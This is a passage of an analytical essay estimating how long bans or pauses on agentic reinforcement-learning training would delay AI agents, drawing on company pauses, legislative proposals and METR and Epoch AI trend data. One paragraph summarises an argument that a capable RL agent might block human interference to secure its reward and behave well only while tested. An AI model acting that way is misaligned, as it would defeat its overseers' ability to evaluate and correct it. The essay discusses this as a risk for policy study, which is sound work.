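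### How much the pauses delayed

OpenAI acknowledges that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and held up parts of Astra's development and release. It doesn't say by how many days. The effect would also be too small to find in benchmark results. Between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, time horizons grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every 100 days. At that rate, two weeks of progress lengthens the horizon by a factor of

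$$2^{14/100} \approx 1.10,$$

or 10%, which is well within METR's measurement error.

Two weeks without RL may also have set OpenAI back by less than two weeks. It continued some smaller-scale training and evaluation, and its engineers could prepare for the next run. A company that expects to resume soon has good reason to use the time this way. A company that never expected to resume would have less reason to build new environments, and the lost progress would grow over time.

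The safeguards that resulted from the pauses might slow agentic training more than the pauses did. OpenAI now monitors all RL that involves tools for its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored. With the same number of chips, OpenAI could generate only 83% (1/1.2) as many practice attempts, a loss of about two months' worth over a year. This is probably an upper estimate, because OpenAI can buy more chips and the added computing varies a good deal between workloads.

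The pauses show that a willing company can separate agentic training from the rest of its work. OpenAI stopped RL on models meant for deployment while continuing other work, and Anthropic could stop individual environments. OpenAI had already classed its frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work because they combine capable models with access to tools. A company willing to comply with a ban on multi-step RL would therefore know roughly which training runs to stop.

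The halts are much weaker evidence about whether companies would comply for years. Both companies had a specific security problem to fix and could resume once they fixed it, whereas a lasting restriction would have no such endpoint. They also kept their existing agents, and OpenAI used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences during the September halt. Developers who had avoided agentic training from the start would have had no agents to sell or use.

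KQED reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. More pauses of a week or two would add up, but each would probably still be shorter than the time a leading model usually stays in the lead.

### Proposals to bind everyone

If every developer had to stop agentic training, no rival could take the leader's place, and the leader's head start would no longer limit the delay. The delay would depend on how long the rule lasted, how well inspectors could enforce it, and how quickly developers could add the missing training afterwards. Several proposals would limit agentic training, most as part of a wider rule.

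The proposal closest to a ban on agentic training itself appeared in *Science* in 2024. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that governments should prohibit the development of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. They were mainly concerned with agents trained with RL. A very capable agent of this kind would have a reason to secure its reward by preventing people from interfering. Testing might not reveal the danger, since the agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

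This is narrower than a ban on multi-step RL because it would leave weaker agents alone. But it is hard to decide which systems are capable enough to be dangerous if nobody can safely build and test them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate a system's capability from the resources used in training, such as computing power. That would work less well for an agent trained with few resources on recordings of another agent, since the resources used in its own training would be a poor guide to what it can do.

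The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ operations and post-training runs that use more than $10^{23}$. The post-training limit matters because someone could otherwise make a large existing model much more capable without training a new one.

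Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took $4.2\times10^{24}$ operations to train, and DeepSeek spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining. If each dollar bought the same number of operations in both stages, post-training would have used about $4\times10^{23}$, four times this limit. The true number may be lower, because generating practice attempts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Even so, the limit would rule out much larger RL runs, which the best future agents will probably need.

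Imitation would fit under it easily. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. The recordings in *daVinci-Dev* came to about 3.1 billion tokens, and the model had 72 billion weights. One pass over them takes about $1.3\times10^{21}$ operations, which is less than a seventieth of MIRI's limit. The draft agreement would therefore restrict the development of better agents much more than the copying of existing ones.

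*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, relies partly on incentives. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. The essay proposes capping training at $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and limiting how fast a system runs. It would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for those that don't.

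If developers were liable for harm caused by their agents, they could still train them, but they would have to weigh the revenue against the damages they might owe. The revenue might well exceed the damages for a coding agent that works under supervision in a limited setting. Liability would be a stronger deterrent for a general agent that acts without supervision, provided that courts could trace harm to its developer. It would do very little to deter a small team that trains an open model and has no assets to lose.

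### Bills and rules in 2026

The strictest measure before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, no one could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced AI system until the department had staff and safety rules. This pause would ban every kind of post-training on those systems, including training them to imitate recorded agents. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

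The House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. GPT-4, at an estimated $2.1\times10^{25}$, would count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, might not, because Epoch AI estimates it took $9.7\times10^{24}$. It scores 149.7 on the Capabilities Index, almost the same as GPT-5's 150.0. If the estimate is right, a developer could train it with another $3\times10^{23}$ operations before reaching the threshold, over 200 times what one pass over the *daVinci-Dev* recordings took. So throughout the pause, a team might legally train a model about as capable as GPT-5 to be a better agent. The bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold each year, which could close this gap for later models.

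The pause would also apply only in the United States. Unless other countries joined, it would delay agents by roughly as long as foreign developers lag behind American ones. The bill therefore calls for international agreements, which Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* identifies as one of the bill's biggest challenges.

Amodei's proposals would slow development without stopping it. In September he called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and on 30 November he published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety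 work.

The waiting period restricts how companies use an agent rather than how they train it. A company could give a model as much agentic training as it liked and release it to customers during the waiting period, before using it in its own research. The rule would delay later agents only to the extent that new models speed up that research. The safety tests could have a larger effect if regulators blocked a model because of what it had learned to do as an agent.

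Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends entirely on a trustworthy regulator, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. If a restriction on agentic training had the same effect, the companies with the best agents might support it to protect their lead.

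Anthropic has also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, according to Axios. It probably specified "lawful" because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. A statute could remove that obstacle and would bind companies that didn't want to join.

At the end of November 2026, no American law limited agentic training, and there appeared to be no such law elsewhere. Both versions of the Sanders bill were still in committee, and according to The Standard, a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The elections that month improved the prospects for legislation, but not enough to make a strict bill likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House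 and 56 in the next Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Public opinion is more favourable. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think too slowly. But Wiblin expects a bill that could survive a veto to be too weak to be especially useful. A more modest requirement, that companies protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models, might attract both parties. OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their own training conditional on security in the summer, but under this requirement a company couldn't decide for itself when it was ready to resume.

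## How long would the delay be?

There appears to be no published estimate of how long restricting agentic training would delay AI agents. A few people have estimated a related quantity, how far RL has already moved AI ahead of its earlier trend. SemiAnalysis credits post-training with 18 months of progress at OpenAI. An online commentator estimated that by the end of 2025, the faster growth of time horizons had put AI about two years ahead of the earlier trend. Neither estimate accounts for what developers would have done instead if they couldn't use RL.

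Public data allow a rough estimate of the delay, because AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time developers turned to RL. Suppose every developer had obeyed a ban on agentic training from early 2024, and progress had therefore continued at its old rate. The delay in reaching a given level of capability would then be the time needed at the old rate minus the time needed at the new one.

### Five doublings of the time horizon

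In its January update, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The best models of mid-2024 had horizons of very roughly 10 minutes. If the horizon grows from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the delay is

$$D = \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right)\,(T_{\text{old}} - T_{\text{new}}),$$

where $T_{\text{old}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ are the times that one doubling takes at the old and new rates.

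Going from a time horizon of 10 minutes to one of 320 takes five doublings. In METR's data since 2024, each doubling takes 89 days, for a total of 445. In METR's original paper, which covers 2019 to 2025, each takes 207 days, for a total of 1,035. The difference is 590 days, or about 19 months, so under the ban an agent as good as Opus 4.5 would have arrived around July 2027.

The delay grows with the time horizon, because each further doubling adds 118 days. For the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, it comes to about two years. Counting from an earlier model would also lengthen the delay. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which had a horizon of only 3.6 minutes on METR's newer tasks, would add about six months. But it's doubtful that RL on long tasks produced those first one and a half doublings, since much of that growth came before OpenAI released its first reasoning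 models in September 2024.

Errors in the horizon estimates also make the delay uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would put the delay anywhere between 16 and 24 months. The interval is wide partly because few long tasks have reliable human times. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

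In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting program had penalised steep curves, so success appeared to fall too gradually as tasks got longer, which overstated the strongest models' horizons. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the delay would be 18 months. METR also tried other reasonable curves, some of which lowered recent horizons by as much as 35%. A 35% cut for Opus 4.5 would reduce the delay to 17 months.

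These corrections change the estimated delay by only a month or two. The choice of the old rate and the assumption that RL explains the change in rate can affect it much more.

### Twenty-six points on Epoch's index

The second calculation uses the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024. Before that date the top score rose by about 8 points a year, and afterwards it rose by about 15, which is about 90% faster.

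The top score on Epoch AI's later table rose by about 26 points from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A rise of that size takes 1.7 years at 15 points a year and 3.3 years at the old rate of about 7.9 points a year, which is 19 months longer.

The two calculations give the same number partly by luck. Without rounding, Epoch's slopes are 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, which give a delay of 17 months. The uncertainty is also much larger than the difference between 17 and 19 months. When Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data, progress sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 in the middle 90% of results. With the new rate held at 15.5 points a year, those factors correspond to delays of 6 and 42 months.

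The second calculation is also not an independent check on the first, because both use many of the same models, from the same few companies, and both rely heavily on programming tasks. If developers trained their models for the kinds of task in benchmarks, both calculations could exaggerate the speed-up in the same way.

Epoch AI also looked for a change of trend in METR's data, and found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. That is far less than the fall in doubling time from 207 days to 89, which compares the recent trend with one covering a much longer period. If the old doubling time was 40% longer than 89 days, five doublings at the old rate would take 623 days, and the delay would be about six months.

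### Models that don't reason

Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer. A 26-point rise would take about two and a half years longer at the slower rate.

The slower figure of 6 points a year is probably too low, however. The record for non-reasoning models barely moved from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year in which these models improved nearly as fast as reasoning models have since. If they could have kept improving by 11 points a year, the delay would be only about six months.

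The same table also contains a lag that can be measured without extrapolation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 136.6 in September 2024. GPT-4.5 was the first model on Epoch AI's non-reasoning list to pass that score, five and a half months later.

This lag might have grown. o1 had reached 142.7 by December 2024, and no model on the non-reasoning list has matched it. But the list ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, by which time developers had turned to reasoning models, so we can't tell from it how far non-reasoning models would have got with the same effort.

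The comparison is also only loosely about agents, because a non-reasoning model can have had much more training in using tools than a reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on the index, or almost half a year of progress at the current rate, but their time horizons are closer. They were almost equal in METR's evaluation of R1, and even the METR figures that Epoch AI lists, 27 minutes for R1 and 18 for V3, differ by only about seven weeks of progress at 89 days per doubling. The index combines many kinds of test, so it measures the delay to general capability, and the delay to agents could be longer or shorter.

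### How much of the speed-up came from RL?

Both 19-month figures depend on the assumption that RL caused the whole speed-up, which Epoch AI doesn't claim. In its first analysis, Epoch AI says only that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL.

To examine the cause more closely, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It did this for the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of maths tests, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

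That is decent evidence that something about reasoning models matters. But several other accelerating curves did well on each measure, and Epoch AI points out that developers began using more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and using more computing power on each answer within the same few months. Under a ban on RL, developers could still use more computing power on each answer, for example by making repeated attempts.

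Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is unlike the work that recent RL has targeted. The result fits the idea that RL caused the speed-up where developers applied it. It also suggests that restricting agentic training would cause a shorter delay for work that RL hasn't targeted, including much of the work that a computer can't score. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

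Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so some of the acceleration may have come from better base models or ordinary post-training. However, the fitting method could have put the date too early, because it requires the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September, two connected lines would fit the jump best by bending before it.

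Suppose, then, that the banned training caused only a share $s$ of the speed-up. Under the ban, progress would run at

$$v = v_{\text{new}} - s\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where each $v$ is a speed, in doublings per day or points per year. If $s$ is one half, a doubling takes 124 days, so five take 622 days, which is 177 more than without the ban.

| Share of the speed-up that the ban prevents | Delay from METR's horizons | Delay from Epoch AI's index |
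|---|---|---|
| All of it | 19 months | 19 months |
| Three quarters | 11 months | 11 months |
| Half | 6 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 2 months | 3 months |

The delay shrinks faster than RL's share of the speed-up, because time is the inverse of speed. If RL caused three quarters of the speed-up rather than all of it, the delay would be more than 40% shorter.

Substitutes for RL would also shorten the delay, whatever caused progress to speed up. Developers who couldn't use RL would have put money and engineers into other methods, and the old rate of progress doesn't include that extra effort. Scaffolds might have recovered a little of the lost progress, though METR found no significant gain from specialised scaffolds over simple ones for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Imitation would have been a weaker substitute in 2024 than it is today because there were no skilled RL-trained agents to copy,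 but developers under a full RL ban could still have paid people to demonstrate long tasks.

For these reasons, 19 months is nearer to an upper bound than to a central estimate, if the historical rates are right. A delay of 6 to 19 months seems more likely for a ban that covered most RL, and the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range. One of the main contributors to METR's original paper warned in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise time horizons are, and the difference between two time-horizon trends is even less precise.

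### What could make it longer

The old rate may be too fast. METR's long series includes models from after developers turned to RL, which shorten its average doubling time. It was 207 days in the original paper and 196 in the January update. A chart by Poleg, which includes models up to April 2026, gives METR's figure as about 188. Using the latest figure would shorten the delay to 16 months, but this doesn't support the view that the delay would be small, because the more trained agents the series includes, the less it measures progress without them.

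One can leave those models out. Epoch AI lists METR's time horizon for GPT-3, from May 2020, as nine seconds. The horizon then doubled about every 225 days to reach 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, which gives a delay of 22 months. Ending instead with GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023 and was hardly better than GPT-4, gives a doubling time of 274 days and a delay of 30 months.

The two results differ so much because progress stalled for most of 2023. The longer delay is more likely if the stall was a sign that text prediction was ceasing to produce gains, and the shorter one is more likely if it was an ordinary gap between generations of models. The comparison is crude because it uses only two end points and mixes METR's old tasks with its new ones.

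GPT-4 was also trained with RL from human feedback, so even the old rate includes some RL. A full RL ban would have ruled out that training, so progress under a ban might have been slower than the old rate.

Trained agents may also speed up AI research, in which case a ban that began today would cause a longer delay than the trends from 2024 and 2025 imply. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment of Anthropic dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. If agents caused the increase and the effect spreads to other companies, progress without restrictions will be faster than one doubling every 89 days, and a restricted world would fall behind more quickly.

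### When the restriction ends

All of these figures are for levels that developers reach while the ban is in force. Once it ends, some of the delay should disappear because developers can add the missing training, which is cheap for simple agents and more expensive for the best ones.

In the 2023 post that began the exchange with Habryka, Paul Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by a day now through better agents would slow it by 0.5 days later, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. Christiano reasoned that making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later, and worried that neglecting agents would create an overhang.

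In reverse, a day lost to a restriction would give back half a day after it ended. If $c$ is the share that comes back, the lasting delay is

$$D_{\text{after}} = (1-c)\,D.$$

Suppose the ban ended on the day the restricted world reached Opus 4.5's level, 19 months late. For later levels, the delay would stay at 19 months with $c = 0$, but would eventually shrink to 9.5 months with $c = 0.5$ and to about two months with $c = 0.9$.

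This extends Christiano's guess far beyond the one-day change he was considering. A change of one day leaves the rest of the world almost as it was, but a change of 590 days would affect which companies survive, how many chips they buy and what their engineers know how to do. Catching up would also take time, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. And Christiano's guess was about scaffolds and prompts, not the training on whole tasks that a ban would withhold, which he expected to matter little.

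The value of $c$ also depends on how much people are already investing. Christiano reasoned that if someone sped up every part of AI development by one day, everything would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset the gain. The average of $c$ over all kinds of progress must therefore be zero, and it should be positive only for neglected kinds. Agents were neglected in 2023, but in 2026 they are one of the main things AI companies spend money on. This is a reason to use a lower $c$ for a ban that began now, although a long ban would make agent training neglected again.

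Some people think that faster progress now leads to faster progress later, because success attracts money and talent. If so, a ban would keep slowing AI after it ended, $c$ would be negative, and the lasting delay would be more than 19 months. Christiano knew of this objection. He thought that both theory and the previous ten years suggested the opposite, but said the issue wasn't completely straightforward.

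The case for momentum looks stronger now than it did then, at least for agents. Revenue from coding agents helps pay for the next base models, and a company without it would have less to spend on everything else. But investors paid for GPT-4 and its successors before agents earned much, and they might have kept paying for better chatbots.

The replies to Christiano's post raised other doubts. One respondent agreed with its main argument, that sharing information about AI capabilities is useful, but was much less sure that speeding up agents is harmless. Another thought that governments might never have to lift a ban on advanced RL, because many capable systems trained by imitation could help them prevent anyone from building RL-trained agents. In that case, agent development would not catch up, and the delay would keep growing.

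Christiano answered that this would take strong global coordination. He also doubted that "no RL" was a useful rule, because it would still allow other methods with similar dangers, such as searching for actions that a model predicts will earn a high reward, or repeatedly training a model on its own best attempts. He thought a limit on model size would be easier to enforce.

Christiano also guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study and governments would be paying attention. At twice the value, a restriction that gains one day now and loses half a day later breaks even. A restriction would be worthwhile only if $c$ were below one half, or if people used the earlier time unusually well.

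### Delay by scope

The length of the delay depends as much on who complies as on what the rule forbids. For cases where only some companies comply, the estimates in the table below are based on the typical seven-week lead of a new model and the four- to seven-month lag of open-weight and Chinese models.

The ranges for worldwide bans from early 2024 are based on guesses about how much of the speed-up each ban would have prevented. A multi-step RL ban would have allowed o1 and other reasoning models, so it would probably have prevented less of the speed-up than a full RL ban. It is unclear how much less, because R1's long training in reasoning seems to have done little to improve its performance as an agent. A full RL ban and an agentic-training ban share a row because they differ only in whether they allow training models to imitate recorded agents, which would have been of little use before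 there were good agents to record.

A ban that began now would leave today's agents in use. While it lasted, the delay to better ones would grow by at most

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = 1 - \frac{89}{207} \approx 57\%$$

of the time that had passed, or about seven months for each year of the ban. If faster research had already halved the new doubling time, it would be more than nine months for each year.

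| Who complies, and with what | Rough delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone gives up agentic training | About seven weeks, and at most about six months | Rivals carry on as before |
| All leading American companies give it up | Four to seven months | Followers keep their pace without a leader to copy |
| Everyone obeys a multi-step RL ban from early 2024 | 2 to 11 months | The banned training caused between a quarter and three quarters of the speed-up |
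| Everyone obeys a full RL ban or an agentic-training ban from early 2024 | 6 to 19 months | The banned training caused at least half of the speed-up |
| The same, for levels reached well after the ban ends | 3 to 10 months | Half of the delay comes back, as Christiano guessed |
| Everyone obeys an agentic-training ban for one year from now | Up to 7 months for new abilities, and none for what agents can already do | Growth falls to the old rate at once |
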